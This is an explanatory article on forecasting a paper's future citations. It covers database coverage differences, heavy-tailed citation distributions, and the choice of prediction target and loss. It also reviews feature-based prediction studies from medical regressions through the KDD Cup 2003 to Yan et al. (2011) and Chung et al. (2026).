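# Predicting a Paper's Future Citations from Early Signs: Methods, History and Failures

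## What is being predicted, and from what information

Citation-count prediction means estimating, when a scientific paper appears or soon afterwards, how many citations it will have some years later. A citation is an entry in one paper's reference list that points to an earlier work. Since the 1960s, researchers in bibliometrics, the quantitative study of publications, have used citation counts as a rough measure of how much attention a paper gets from other scientists. The measure is rough because authors cite for many reasons, and a paper that many people want to refute can collect as many citations as one they admire.

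### How databases count citations

A citation database collects the reference lists of the papers it covers and compares each reference with its own records. In Web of Science, one of the main databases, a paper's citation count is the number of matches (Bornmann and Leydesdorff, 2016, *Skewness of citation impact data and covariates of citation distributions*). The count therefore misses a citation if the database does not cover the citing paper or fails to match the reference to the right record.

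The Institute for Scientific Information introduced the first of these databases, the Science Citation Index, in 1964 and moved its indexes online in 1997 under the name Web of Science. The publisher Elsevier launched Scopus in late 2004, and Google Scholar followed within weeks. Web of Science and Scopus mostly include papers from journals that their own reviewers have approved. Google Scholar crawls the web and includes anything that looks academic. OpenAlex, a free database that the nonprofit OurResearch launched in 2022, compiles records from open sources and leaves the filtering to its users. The two selective databases are smaller and more heavily English as a result. *The 'Big Three' of Scientific Information* (Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado, 2026) reports about 97 million records for the core of Web of Science, more than 100 million for Scopus and about 260 million for OpenAlex.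 At least 95% of the articles in the two selective databases are in English, compared with 68% in OpenAlex.

The same documents can have about three times as many citations in one database as in another. Martín-Martín, Thelwall and colleagues (2020) measured this difference in *Google Scholar, Microsoft Academic, Scopus, Dimensions, Web of Science, and OpenCitations' COCI*. They pooled all the citations to 2,515 highly cited documents from 2006 that they could find in six databases, about 3.07 million in total. Google Scholar had 88% of these citations. Dimensions, a commercial database from 2018, had 54%, and COCI, which relies on reference lists that publishers have made public, had 28%. The documents were all in English and came from Google Scholar's own lists of most-cited papers, so the exact percentages may not carry over to ordinary papers.

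Coverage explains most of these gaps. The other cause is the overlooked match, where a database contains the citing article but misses the link. *Detecting incoherent citation data among three bibliometric platforms* (Rodrigues, Lopes and Batista, 2025) gives a small example. Suppose Web of Science lists articles 1, 4 and 6 as citing a paper, Scopus lists 1, 2, 3 and 4, and OpenAlex lists 1 and 5. Six articles cite the paper, but no database lists more than four. If a search shows that Web of Science contains article 2 but not 3 or 5, its count should be four instead of three. When Rodrigues and colleagues ran this check on 1,989 real papers, they found 1,075 overlooked citations in Web of Science and 1,137 in Scopus, a little over half a citation per paper in each. Some of these errors come from misspelt names or garbled identification codes, such as a zero replaced by the letter O.

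Databases disagree even about when a paper came out. Torres-Salinas and Arroyo-Machado cite a comparison of records from 2021 to 2023 in which OpenAlex and Web of Science gave different publication years for 8.1% of papers, mainly because OpenAlex tends to record the date a paper first appeared online, while Web of Science tends to record the date of the journal issue. This discrepancy is serious when predicting a paper's citations after one year. A forecast of "forty citations in five years" needs to name the database and the date the five years begin.

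### The forecast date and the horizon

Two points in time define a forecasting problem. The forecast date is when someone makes the prediction, which may use only information that existed by then. The horizon is the time after publication at which citations are counted. A five-year forecast made two years after publication therefore covers only three years of new citations, added to the two years already counted.

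Forecast horizons range from months to decades. *PreScience* (2026), a collection of forecasting tasks about science, uses twelve months. *LLM4Impact* (Cao, Flicke and colleagues, 2026) forecasts the citation count at each of the first five months and each of the first five years. Some models of citation growth aim to predict counts thirty years ahead.

The rule about the forecast date is hard to obey because databases keep updating their records. If a 2012 paper's author has since become famous, the author's citation total downloaded today includes citations received after 2012. The totals for the works in the paper's reference list also include later citations. Cao and colleagues reset every citation count in a paper's surroundings to its value in the year of publication.

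What a forecaster has to work with depends on how long after publication the forecast date falls, and there are roughly three situations.

At publication a paper has no citations, a situation computer scientists call a cold start. The forecaster knows who wrote it, where it appeared, which works it cites and what it says, and can use this information to compute features, the measured properties that a model takes as input. *Prediction Methods and Applications in the Science of Science* (Hou, Pan and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual ones. Author features include team size, institutions and the h-index, which is the largest number h such that an author has h papers with at least h citations each. (An author whose papers have 10, 8, 5, 4 and 1 citations has an h-index of 4.) For the venue, the journal or conference where the paper appeared, the best-known feature is the journal impact factor,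 the average number of citations that a journal's articles from the previous two years receive in the current year. Features of the paper itself include its length, its number of references and the popularity of its topic. In practice much of this information is missing. In a dataset that Cao and colleagues built around two million papers, author information covers 99.5% of the dataset, venues 46.1% and institution identifiers 7.7%.

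Some months later, the forecaster can add the first citations and other early signs of attention, such as downloads. For most papers, this adds little information. About 90% of the monthly citation counts that Cao and colleagues used to train their model are zero, so a paper without citations at that stage looks like nearly every other paper, and only the few with citations stand out.

Several years after publication, a paper has a citation trajectory, which is its citation count from year to year. A forecaster can extend this curve and may ignore the authors and the text. By then the forecaster also knows who has cited the paper, from which countries and in which journals. This evidence is much better than what was available at publication, but many of the decisions the forecast could have informed have already been made.

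### How unequally papers collect citations

Citation counts are awkward to predict, whatever the forecast date, because they have a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few papers collect a very large share of all citations and most collect few. *Citation Statistics From 110 Years of Physical Review* (Redner, 2005) analysed all the papers in a leading family of physics journals from 1893 to 2003, counting only citations from within the family. The 353,268 papers received 3,110,839 citations, an average of 8.8 each. Nearly 70% of the papers had fewer than ten citations, 2.3% had more than fifty, and eleven papers had more than a thousand. The most cited, a 1965 paper by Walter Kohn and Lu Sham on calculating the behaviour of electrons, had 3,227.

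In such a distribution, the mean is a poor guide to how often a typical paper is cited. *Eleven Years of BRACIS* (2026), a study of about a thousand papers from a Brazilian conference on artificial intelligence, reports a mean of 6.5 citations and a median of 2, with the top 1% of papers receiving 27% of all citations. A forecaster who predicted the mean for every paper would have guessed too high for more than three quarters of them.

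Measured citation inequality depends partly on how long citations are counted. Bornmann and Leydesdorff examined nearly three million articles from all fields, counting citations up to the end of 2014. Among articles from 1990, the top 10% received 57.6% of the citations and the bottom half received less than 10%. Among articles from 2010, the top 10% received nearly half. The older articles had 20 more years for their citation counts to diverge, which could explain some of the difference. Bornmann and Leydesdorff interpret it as a sign that authors now concentrate less on the most-cited papers, which may also be right.

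The share of papers with no citations varies even more, and it depends mostly on which papers are counted. *Citation Analysis of Computer Systems Papers* (2023) found that only 1.5% of papers from a set of computer systems conferences were still uncited after five years, and cites an estimate of 44.8% for computer science as a whole. Redner's *Citation Statistics From More Than a Century of Physical Review* gives 6.6% for the physics data, against 47% for a much broader collection of journals. A method that does well on papers from leading venues has therefore been tested on few uncited papers, though these make up much of the wider literature.

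Much of the theory of citation growth rests on two tendencies. One is cumulative advantage, also called preferential attachment, in which papers already cited attract further citations because they are cited. Redner looked for it by comparing each paper's citations up to 1999 with its new citations in 2000. The new citations rose almost in proportion to the earlier ones, at least for papers with fewer than about 150 earlier citations. Cumulative advantage would produce this pattern, but one would also expect something like it if some papers were more useful than others and stayed so.

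The second tendency, ageing, has the opposite effect, as a paper becomes less able to attract new citations as it gets older. In Redner's data, the average citation came 6.2 years after the cited paper appeared. For papers with more than a hundred citations, the average was 11.7 years, so a forecaster has to look furthest ahead for the papers that contribute most to the total.

### Who wants the forecasts

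Readers want help with the volume of new work. Redner suggested journals that would reprint only highly cited papers, so that physicists could skip most of the literature. Such journals would have to wait for citations to accumulate, while a forecast would offer a similar filter at publication. Readers would need only a rough ordering of this month's papers in one field, and a mistake would waste about an hour of a reader's time.

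Funders and hiring committees already use citation counts when deciding on grants and promotions, but the counts help least with recent work, which is often what an applicant most wants them to consider. A funder with hundreds of applications can tolerate errors on single papers if they average out, provided that the forecasts are comparable between fields with different citation habits. A hiring committee may be judging one person on four or five papers, so it needs forecasts that are accurate for each paper and some idea of how wrong each could be. This is the hardest thing to supply because a few papers receive far more citations than most.

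Search and recommendation services have to rank thousands of new papers, so they need features that a program can collect automatically. More recently, developers of software that writes research papers have wanted a quick way to score its output. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (2025) points out that a newly generated manuscript has no citation history and no author with a track record, so the score has to come from the text alone.

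### Timeline

- 1960s and 1970s: Derek de Solla Price published his study of networks of scientific papers in 1965. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton described how recognition flows to scientists who already have it, which he called the Matthew effect. Price later gave cumulative advantage its name and a mathematical form.
- 2002 to 2008: Medical researchers used regressions to forecast the citations of journal articles. In 2003 the KDD Cup, an annual data-mining contest, included citation prediction among its tasks.
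- From 2011: Computer scientists trained machine-learning models on large bibliographic databases.
- 2013: Dashun Wang, Chaoming Song and Albert-László Barabási published the WSB model, the best known of the mechanistic models, which try to describe the process by which papers gain citations.
- From about 2019: Neural networks began to forecast citations from the text of abstracts and whole papers.
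- 2025 and 2026: Language models took over much of this work. *ForeCite* (2025) adapted them to predict citation rates, and *SciImpact* (2026) tested whether they can tell which of two papers will have more impact. In October 2026 Cao and colleagues combined a language model with data on the network of authors, venues and references around each new paper.

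## Choosing the target: counts, logarithms, ranks or classes

After choosing a database, a forecast date and a horizon, a forecaster still has to choose the target, the quantity the model learns to predict. It can be the citation count, its logarithm, the count relative to other papers in the field, a rank, a class such as "top 10%", or which of two papers will have more citations. These targets all come from the same citation data but can lead to very different forecasts for the same paper.

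### Raw counts and the choice of loss

The raw count is the easiest target to explain, and it is the natural choice for a funder who wants to know how many citations a hundred papers will collect in total. However, a few papers dominate the training. Training adjusts a model to reduce its loss, which is the total penalty for its errors. If the penalty is the squared error, missing one paper's count by 1,000 citations adds as much to the loss as missing ten thousand papers' counts by 10 each.

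The loss also determines what the forecast means. Even a very good model can only estimate the range of likely outcomes for similar papers, but the forecast has to be a single number. Average squared error is smallest when that number is the mean of the outcomes, and average absolute error is smallest when it is the median. The median minimizes absolute error because raising the forecast by one citation reduces the error for every outcome above it and increases the error for every outcome below, so raising it helps until half the outcomes lie on each side.

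Many models predict log(count + 1) instead of the raw count, adding the 1 because zero has no logarithm. On this scale, equal steps represent equal ratios, so a few huge counts no longer dominate. The prediction that minimizes squared error is then the mean of the logarithms, which converts back to roughly the geometric mean of the citation counts.

For example, suppose a paper's possible citation counts follow a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms form a bell curve. Let the median be 5 citations, the median five-year count in Cao and colleagues' training data, and let the logarithms have a standard deviation of 1.3. About two thirds of such papers end up with between 1.4 and 18 citations. The mean is 5 × exp(1.3²/2), or about 11.6, and the most likely value is 5 × exp(−1.3²), or about 0.9.

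| Penalty | Best forecast | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | Mean | 11.6 |
| Absolute error | Median | 5 |
| Squared error on logarithms | Geometric mean | 5 (about 5.7 with the added 1) |
| The same penalty for any miss, however small | Most likely value | 0.9 |

The largest of these "best" forecasts is more than twelve times the smallest, but each is correct for a different purpose. The funder adding up citations needs the mean, although only about a quarter of the papers will reach it. A reader who wants to know how a typical paper of this kind will do needs the median.

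### Why forecasts made in logarithms come out low

Three papers with 0, 9 and 99 citations have an average of 36. Averaging their logarithms gives a much lower figure. Adding 1 to each count gives 1, 10 and 100, whose base-10 logarithms are 0, 1 and 2. The average logarithm is 1, which converts back to 10, or 9 citations after subtracting the added 1. The result is lower because the logarithm shrinks the large counts before averaging, and converting the average back does not restore them.

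In the log-normal example, forecasts of 5 citations for each of a hundred papers would add up to 500, while the expected total is about 1,160. The usual correction is to multiply each forecast by exp(variance/2), where the variance is that of the log citations left unexplained by the model. Here the factor is 2.3. If the model's features explained half of the variance, it would be about 1.5, so uncorrected forecasts fall further short when the model explains less. A single factor for all papers will be wrong if some fields are harder to predict than others.

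The models in *PreScience* predict the logarithm of the twelve-month citation count and convert their forecasts directly back into citations. This does little harm to the benchmark's mean absolute error, which is lowest for forecasts near the median, but the sum of the forecasts would probably be too low.

Logarithms suit decisions that depend on orders of magnitude, such as whether a paper is more likely to get 3 citations or 30. They are less useful to someone who cares about the most cited papers, because the difference between 1,000 and 2,000 citations is about as large on this scale as the difference between none and one.

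### Dividing by the field average

A hundred citations mean different things in different fields. Among papers from 1999, Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*, found that papers with a hundred citations were about fifty times as common in developmental biology as in aerospace engineering. They divided each paper's count c by c₀, the average for papers from the same field and year:

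c_f = c / c₀

The averages were 38.67 in developmental biology and 5.65 in aerospace engineering. An aerospace paper with 20 citations therefore scores 3.5 and outranks a developmental biology paper with 100, which scores 2.6. *Have we reached the beginning of the end for review papers?* (2025) still uses this ratio, under the name "normalised citation index", to compare review papers with other papers.

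Dividing by the average gives every field the same average, but fields can still differ in how unequally their papers share the citations. Radicchi and colleagues claimed that they hardly do. After the division, the fields they examined all followed nearly the same curve, a log-normal whose logarithms had a variance of 1.3 (a standard deviation of 1.14, slightly less spread than in the example above). As a test, they pooled the papers and looked at the top 20%, which should contain about 20% of each field's papers if the ranking is fair. The standard deviation of this percentage across fields fell from 12.4 points with raw counts to 1.15 with rescaled counts, close to the 1.09 expected from chance alone.

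The claim did not hold up well in a larger test. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) examined 184 fields instead of 14 and included uncited papers, which the earlier study had left out. If the claim were true, about 10% of the papers in every field would belong to the overall top 10%. The share was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, whereas chance alone would produce about 13 such fields. It was 7% in crystallography and 14% in the materials science of paper and wood. Fields that deviated in 1999 had mostly deviated in the same direction in 1994, so chance cannot explain most of the pattern.

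Uncited papers were a large part of the problem. In petroleum engineering, about two thirds of papers had no citations after ten years, which lowers the field average and raises the score of every cited paper. When Waltman and colleagues removed the uncited papers, 23 of 176 fields fell outside the range, compared with an expected 14. Few papers would be uncited under a log-normal curve. *Universality of Performance Indicators based on Citation and Reference Counts* (2011) calculates that with a mean of 10 and the usual variance, only about 2% of papers would fall below half a citation.

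*Semantic Analysis for Automated Evaluation of the Potential Impact of Research Articles* (2021) reports almost the same average citations for zoology and remote sensing, 6.0 and 5.9, but medians of 4 and 1. A paper with 4 citations therefore gets almost the same score in both fields when normalised by the field average, although 4 is the median in zoology and well above the median in remote sensing.

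Waltman and colleagues still defend dividing by the average. They argue that in some fields a few papers may really matter far more than the rest, and that forcing every field into the same distribution would hide this. This is a reasonable argument for measuring impact, but it is less helpful for picking an equal share of papers from each field, which calls for ranking papers within their fields.

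A forecaster has to fix the field and the horizon together because papers in different fields collect citations at different speeds. In Radicchi and colleagues' data, haematology papers from 2004 had on average 2.3 times as many citations as nuclear physics papers from the same year. Among papers from 1990, which had 14 more years to collect citations, the ratio was 3.0. The fields may have changed between 1990 and 2004, but using averages from old papers to rescale a three-year forecast would probably put one field at a disadvantage. The shape of the distribution also depends on the horizon. When Waltman and colleagues counted citations for three years instead of ten, the differences between fields became much larger.

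Converting a normalised forecast, such as "twice the field average after five years", into a citation count also requires a forecast of the field average. In Cao and colleagues' data, the median five-year count rose from 5 for papers published from 2005 to 2017 to 6 for those published from 2018 to 2020.

### Percentiles and scores between 0 and 1

A percentile gives the share of comparable papers that a paper outranks. It needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, and one very highly cited paper cannot distort it. This makes it a good target for comparing applicants from different fields. But percentiles don't show how far apart papers are in citations. In the log-normal example, moving from the 50th to the 51st percentile takes less than a fifth of a citation, while moving from the 98th to the 99th takes about 31. Ties are also a problem at short horizons, when most papers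 have no citations and so share the same rank.

Some recent models predict a score that looks like a percentile but comes from a fitted curve. One such score is the Topic Normalized Citation Success Index (TNCSI), which runs from 0 to 1. Zhao, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *From Words to Worth*, adapted it to new papers. They have ChatGPT name the paper's topic and retrieve 1,000 papers on that topic published within six months of it. They fit an exponential curve to the citation counts of those papers and calculate the share of the curve below the paper's own count.

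Fitting an exponential curve in the standard way gives a score of 1 − exp(−c/c₀), where c₀ is now the average count of the 1,000 papers. TNCSI is therefore the field-normalised count again, compressed into the range from 0 to 1. Zhao and colleagues interpret it as the probability that a paper outperforms others in its field, but this is right only if citations follow an exponential curve, which has a much thinner tail than a log-normal. In the log-normal example, the median paper would score 0.35 instead of 0.5. A paper with five times the average would score 0.993, almost the same as one with fifty times the average.

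The squeezing seems to help training. Zhao and colleagues trained the same language model on three targets and measured how well it ranked high-impact papers at the top of a list, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The model's score was 0.403 when trained on raw counts, 0.594 with another field-normalised ratio and 0.901 with the adapted TNCSI. Their papers came from 2020 to 2022, so part of the gap may arise because raw counts favour older papers, and a paper's age is hard to infer from its title and abstract.

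### Classes

Someone choosing fifty papers for a reading list may only need to know which papers are likely to reach the top 10% or the top 1%. A model for this target can output a probability, which is easy to use in a decision and gives some indication of the uncertainty. However, the target ignores differences within a class. In the log-normal example, the top 10% begins at about 26 citations and the top 1% at about 103. With the top 10% as the target, papers with 27 and 100 citations count as equal successes, while one with 25 counts as a failure. The top 1% also gives a model few positive examples to learn from, ten in every thousand papers.

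Cutoffs can also be fixed numbers of citations. Cao and colleagues use classes of fewer than 10, 10 to 99, and 100 or more as an additional training signal. In the log-normal example, these classes would contain about 70%, 29% and 1% of papers. Fixed cutoffs are easy to understand, but they become easier to reach as citation rates rise and are harder to reach in some fields than in others.

An earlier proposal used a different cutoff for each author. In *Can Scientific Impact Be Predicted?*, Dong, Johnson and Chawla (2016) considered citation counts too skewed to predict well by regression. They instead predicted whether a paper's count would reach its main author's h-index five years later, which meant predicting the h-index too. On the F1 score, which penalises both false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 1, their model reached 0.99 for papers that were already out and 0.77 for new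 ones. The older papers were probably easier because many had already passed the cutoff or were far below it. Authors may find this target useful for judging their own work, but it is a poor way to compare authors, since a paper with 12 citations can pass a student's cutoff and miss a professor's.

### Which of two papers will be cited more

Pairwise comparison, which predicts which of two papers will be cited more, avoids the need to choose a scale. If both papers come from the same field and month, the effects of field averages and publication dates largely cancel out. This suits anyone who has to choose between papers, but it doesn't predict whether the winner will have 6 citations or 600.

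Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, trained language models on the titles and abstracts of about 720,000 such pairs. The best model chose the more cited paper in 82.7% of test pairs, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no such training. They showed each pair in both orders and required the right answer both times, so random guessing would score 25%. But they tested only pairs in which the papers differed by at least 32 citations and the less cited one had at most half as many as the other. If citations followed the log-normal example, only about one random pair in nine would qualify.

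Papers with similar forecasts are hard to rank even with the best possible information. If one paper has a median forecast of 10 citations and another has 5, both with the spread used above, the first will end up with more citations only about 65% of the time. Citation counts also overlap between journals. The citation success index is the chance that a random article from one journal has more citations than a random article from another. *Citation success index* (2016) reports a value of 17% for a journal with an impact factor of about 10 compared with *Nature*.

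To rank many papers, a forecaster can combine the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry model, which *Allocate Marginal Reviews to Borderline Papers Using LLM Comparative Ranking* (2026) applies to conference submissions. It gives each paper i a strength θᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / (exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ))

A computer finds the paper strengths that make the observed comparison results most likely. A paper that is one unit stronger than another should win 73% of comparisons between them. This avoids a common problem with direct ratings, where a judge's idea of a "7" can drift from one paper to the next.

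*From Replication to Redesign* (2025) compared the two approaches on submissions to ICLR 2024, a machine-learning conference. Papers that a GPT model selected through pairwise comparisons averaged 20.0 citations, against 11.4 for papers it selected by rating each one individually. Papers that human reviewers accepted averaged 19.4, and a random selection averaged 8.6. Citation counts are heavy-tailed, so a few highly cited papers could account for much of the difference.

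### Errors on different scales

Errors on different targets can't be compared directly because each target has its own units. For papers from 2018 to 2020, Cao and colleagues report a root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) of 0.717 on log counts and 0.232 on TNCSI for the first year after publication. An error of 0.717 in natural logarithms means being wrong by a factor of about two, while 0.232 is almost a quarter of the whole TNCSI scale, so the smaller number doesn't show that TNCSI is easier to predict. The two sets of predictions put the papers in a similar order, with a rank correlation of about 0.80.

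The choice of scale also affects how much harder longer forecasts appear. Between the one-year and five-year forecasts, the error rises by a third on log counts, from 0.717 to 0.951, but by only 9% on TNCSI, from 0.232 to 0.253. Citation counts spread out as papers get older, while TNCSI stays between 0 and 1.

A change of scale can also change which method looks best. *PreScience* compares a model based on a paper's title and abstract with one based on numbers such as the authors' h-indices and the citation counts of the references. The numerical model's predictions correlate better with actual citations on raw counts (0.36 to 0.29), but the text model's correlate better on logarithms (0.49 to 0.42). The raw correlation depends heavily on a few highly cited papers, so the numerical model may be better at identifying those and the text model better at sorting the rest.

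## Predicting at publication from authors, venue and references

The feature-based approach forecasts a paper's citations at publication. It fits a model to older papers' authors, venues and references, using their known later citations, and then applies the model to the new paper.

### Early forecasts in medicine

Callaham and colleagues (2002), in *Journal prestige, publication bias, and other characteristics associated with citation*, started with research submitted to a 1991 emergency medicine meeting. They counted citations over 3.5 years for the studies that were later published in journals. Because the sample came from a meeting rather than a list of leading journals, it could include work published in obscure journals.

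They analysed the data with classification and regression trees. This method splits the papers into two groups on one feature, such as a journal impact factor above or below 3, using the split that makes citation counts within each group as similar as possible. It then splits each group again. The forecast for a new paper is the average citation count of its group. The strongest predictor was the journal's impact factor.

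Lokker and colleagues (2008), in *Prediction of citation counts for clinical articles at two years*, studied 1,274 articles from 105 journals, all published in the first half of 2005. Within three weeks of each article's publication, they collected 20 features of the article and its journal, some of them from an online service that rates new articles. They fitted a regression, which forecasts citations as a weighted sum of the features, to a random 60% of the articles and tested it on the rest. According to *Bibliometrics of systematic reviews*, a later study of medical citations, the regression had an R² of 0.60, meaning that it accounted for 60% of the variation in citation counts.

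This is a high figure for such an early forecast, but the sample was unusual. Every article had already passed a basic check of its methods, and about a quarter were Cochrane reviews or reports from a database of health technology assessments. Some of the 0.60 may come from telling these apart from ordinary journal articles. Because the split was random, the articles used for checking came out in the same six months as the others, so the test doesn't show whether the weights would have worked a year later.

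Lawrence Fu and Constantin Aliferis (2008) instead predicted only whether an article would pass a given number of citations. They used a support vector machine, which treats each paper as a point in a space with one dimension per feature and looks for the boundary that separates the two classes with the widest gap. Their work was part of a larger effort to filter the medical literature automatically, which Fu (2008) describes in a dissertation. Ibáñez and colleagues (2009), in *Predicting citation count of bioinformatics papers within four years of publication*, took up the idea with three classes (few, some and many citations) and compared several methods. They used only abstracts and built a separate model for each of the first four years and each section of the journal *Bioinformatics*.

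*Research prioritization through prediction of future impact on biomedical science* (2013) notes that biomedical forecasts from this period typically combined the first author's past papers and citations with the article's title, abstract and MeSH terms. MeSH terms are subject headings from a standard medical vocabulary. Indexers may add or revise them after publication, so a model that uses them may rely on information that was not available at publication.

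### The KDD Cup and the problem of predicting change

The 2003 KDD Cup gave contestants a large archive of physics papers, including full texts, citation links and some download records. *KDD Cup 2003 Winners* (Piatetsky-Shapiro, 2003) describes the first task as predicting how many citations each paper would receive in the three months before the conference. Contestants actually had to submit the change in citations from one quarter to the next, as *Predicting citation rates for physics papers* (Perlich, Provost and Macskassy, 2003) explains.

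Author and quality features explain less about changes in citations than about citation counts. A good paper by a well-known author gets more citations than a weak one in every quarter, so subtracting one quarter from the next removes much of that difference. The papers also already had citation histories, and the winners, Manjunatha, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues (2003), based their predictions on these in *Citation prediction using time series approach KDD Cup 2003 (task 1)*. Perlich and colleagues came second with an ordered probit model, which computes a score from the features, adds normally distributed noise and compares the result with a series of cutoffs. In a simple version with two cutoffs, a result below both means a fall in citations, a result between them means no change, and a result above both means a rise.

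The three best errors were 1,329, 1,360 and 1,398, so the winner's error was about 5% lower than the third-placed entry's. The announcement gives no score for a naive baseline, not even the obvious one of predicting no change for every paper. The scores therefore rank the contestants but do not show whether any of them did much better than guessing.

Another trivial forecast, a small rise for every paper, might have beaten "no change". According to Perlich and colleagues, the organisers scored only papers that received more than five citations in the quarter after the deadline. This rule favoured papers whose citations were rising, since it would include a paper that went from four citations to eight but exclude one that went from eight to four. Perlich and colleagues called the selection of training data critical for this reason.

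Castillo, Donato and Gionis (2007) predicted citations using linear regression on a paper's early citations, its authors' reputation and information about who had cited it, according to *To Better Stand on the Shoulder of Giants* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2012). Their method still required waiting for the first citations.

### Ten features and 1.56 million papers

Yan, Tang and colleagues (2011) ran the best-known test of forecasting at publication in *Citation Count Prediction*. They used 1,558,499 computer-science papers, with about 20 million citations between them, from the academic search site ArnetMiner. They tested the one-year forecast on 10,000 random papers from 2009, the five-year forecast on 10,000 from 2005, and the ten-year forecast on 10,000 from 2000. They computed the features from earlier years only.

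For each of the ten features, the table gives the R² of a model that uses only that feature and the R² of a model that uses the other nine.

| Feature | What it measures | Alone | Other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author Rank | Authors' position when ranked by average citations per paper | 0.486 | 0.375 |
| Venue Rank | The same kind of ranking for journals and conferences | 0.337 | 0.593 |
| h-index | The authors' h-index | 0.244 | 0.536 |
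| Productivity | Number of papers by the authors | 0.198 | 0.613 |
| Diversity | How widely the paper spreads over topics | 0.157 | 0.645 |
| Authority | Standing of the authors' papers in the citation network | 0.155 | 0.647 |
| Recency | Years since publication | 0.101 | 0.677 |
| Topic Rank | Average citations of the paper's topics | 0.079 | 0.721 |
| Sociality | Number of co-authors | 0.056 | 0.731 |
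| Venue Centrality | Standing of the venue in the network of venues | 0.049 | 0.762 |

The two content features rely on a program that finds 100 topics, each a group of words that tend to occur together, and estimates how much of each paper belongs to each topic. To measure a topic's popularity, Yan and colleagues divide every paper's citations among its topics. A paper with 20 citations that is 70% data mining and 30% mobile networks gives 14 citations to the first and 6 to the second. Diversity is the entropy of the paper's topic shares pᵢ:

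Diversity = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

With natural logarithms, a paper on a single topic has a diversity of 0, one split evenly between two topics has 0.69, and one spread evenly over all 100 has 4.6. The idea is that a methods paper useful to many areas should have a wide audience.

Authority adapts PageRank, the algorithm that Google first used to rank web pages. Each paper i has a score

A(i) = 0.85 × Σⱼ A(j) M(j,i) + 0.15/N

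where N is the number of papers and M(j,i) is the share of paper j's score that passes to paper i. The shares are larger for papers with similar texts. A paper scores well if high-scoring papers cite it, and an author's authority is the sum over all of the author's papers. Venue Centrality applies a similar calculation to citations between venues.

Yan and colleagues fed the features into four methods. The regression tree did best:

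| Features in the regression tree | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 0.683 | 0.752 | 0.786 |
| Author features only | 0.549 | 0.571 | 0.611 |
| Venue features only | 0.315 | 0.332 | 0.373 |
| Content features only | 0.100 | 0.105 | 0.155 |
| All except author features | 0.303 | 0.372 | 0.418 |
| All except venue features | 0.562 | 0.589 | 0.643 |
| All except content features | 0.697 | 0.705 | 0.723 |

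These figures are more useful for comparing features than for judging accuracy, because Yan and colleagues used a formula for R² that can give wrong forecasts a high score. The method mattered much less than the features. At ten years, plain linear regression reached an R² of 0.767, and the weakest method, which averages the citations of the five most similar papers, reached 0.725. Removing the author features from the tree model lowered its R² by 0.368.

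Nearly all of that loss seems to come from one feature, Author Rank. Without it, the other nine features reach 0.375, within the range of 0.303 to 0.418 that the tree reaches with no author features. Author Rank orders people by their average citations per paper, so the model is largely predicting that an author's next paper will be cited about as often as their previous ones.

The weak result for content may be due more to the two features used to measure it than to content itself. In the same year, Yogatama and colleagues (2011), in *Predicting a Scientific Community's Response to an Article*, found that text significantly improved forecasts that already used authors, topics and venues. Other researchers changed the model instead. For example, Chakraborty, Kumar and colleagues (2014) forecast citations in two stages.

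### A stricter test in 2026

Chung, Kahi and Singh (2026), in *Publication time valid prediction of citation risk outcomes*, made the reference list central, whereas none of Yan's ten features describes it. They collected 9,424 research articles published from 2017 to 2022 in seven gastroenterology journals, and 8,409 of these had a usable reference list. They mainly tried to predict whether an article would have three citations or fewer within two years, as 38% of the articles with two-year counts did.

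The basic model used the journal, the year and several measures of the references: how old they were, what types of work they were, how many citations they had when the new article appeared, and whether the article combined separate lines of earlier research. References can predict citations because they indicate a paper's research area. A paper that cites recent, popular work is probably in an active area, where many researchers will soon write papers that could cite it.

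Chung and colleagues trained the model on articles up to 2019, tuned it on 2020 and tested it on 2021, then shifted each period forward by a year and tested it on 2022. Among the tenth of test articles that the model ranked most likely to be little cited, 93.5% had three citations or fewer. Articles with more than twenty citations were harder to identify. They made up 11.8% of the collection and 46% of the tenth that the model ranked most likely to have that many.

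In a separate comparison, Chung and colleagues tried to identify the least-cited third of articles. Author history alone gave an F1 score of 0.513. References, journal and context gave 0.585, and adding the full author history lowered the score to 0.569. Chung and colleagues conclude that author history is informative but redundant. That may overstate its value, since labelling every article as least-cited would give an F1 of 0.5 if exactly a third of them were.

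The two studies posed different problems, which may explain why this result looks like the opposite of Yan's. Yan's papers came from all of computer science, where an author's record also indicates which part of the field a paper belongs to. Chung's articles came from one specialty, and the model already had the journal and the references. Yan and colleagues also predicted citation counts, so a few very highly cited papers dominate their result, while Chung and colleagues predicted which papers would do badly.

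The 2026 study also shows how much a forecast's success can depend on differences between journals. The share of articles with three citations or fewer ranged from 7.5% in one journal to 76.3% in another. The latter had a median of only five references per article, which suggests that many of its records were short items and not full research papers. A model can do well on such a collection by recognising those items. For a model that also used titles and abstracts, Chung and colleagues found that 96.2% of the tenth of articles it flagged had few citations across all seven journals, compared with 81.5% when they looked at a single journal. Little-cited articles were nearly as common in that journal as in the whole test set, so a difference in base rates can't explain much of the drop.

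### Why an author's record predicts citations

The simplest explanation is that some people have the ability to repeatedly write papers that others find useful. If this is the main cause, an author's average citations per paper should predict better than the number of papers or co-authors. In Yan's data it does, scoring 0.486 against 0.198 for the number of papers and 0.056 for the number of co-authors. The 2012 follow-up found that an author's total past citations were only weakly related to how well a paper did, while the h-index had an almost linear relationship with average citations. However, an author's average also depends on the field, the journals and how well known the author is, so the same evidence fits other explanations.

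One of these is topic. A mediocre paper on a fashionable problem can collect more citations than an excellent one on a problem that few people study, and most authors stay with the same problems for years. If topic were the whole explanation, author history would not improve a model that already includes topic. In Yan's data it improves such a model a great deal, raising R² from 0.418 to 0.786 at ten years. But the model divides all of computer science into only 100 topics, so an author's record may reveal a paper's niche much better than its topic shares do. Chung's results support this, since author history added nothing to a model with detailed information about the references. They don't settle the matter, because that model also included the journal, and editors may select papers for their quality or for their authors' names.

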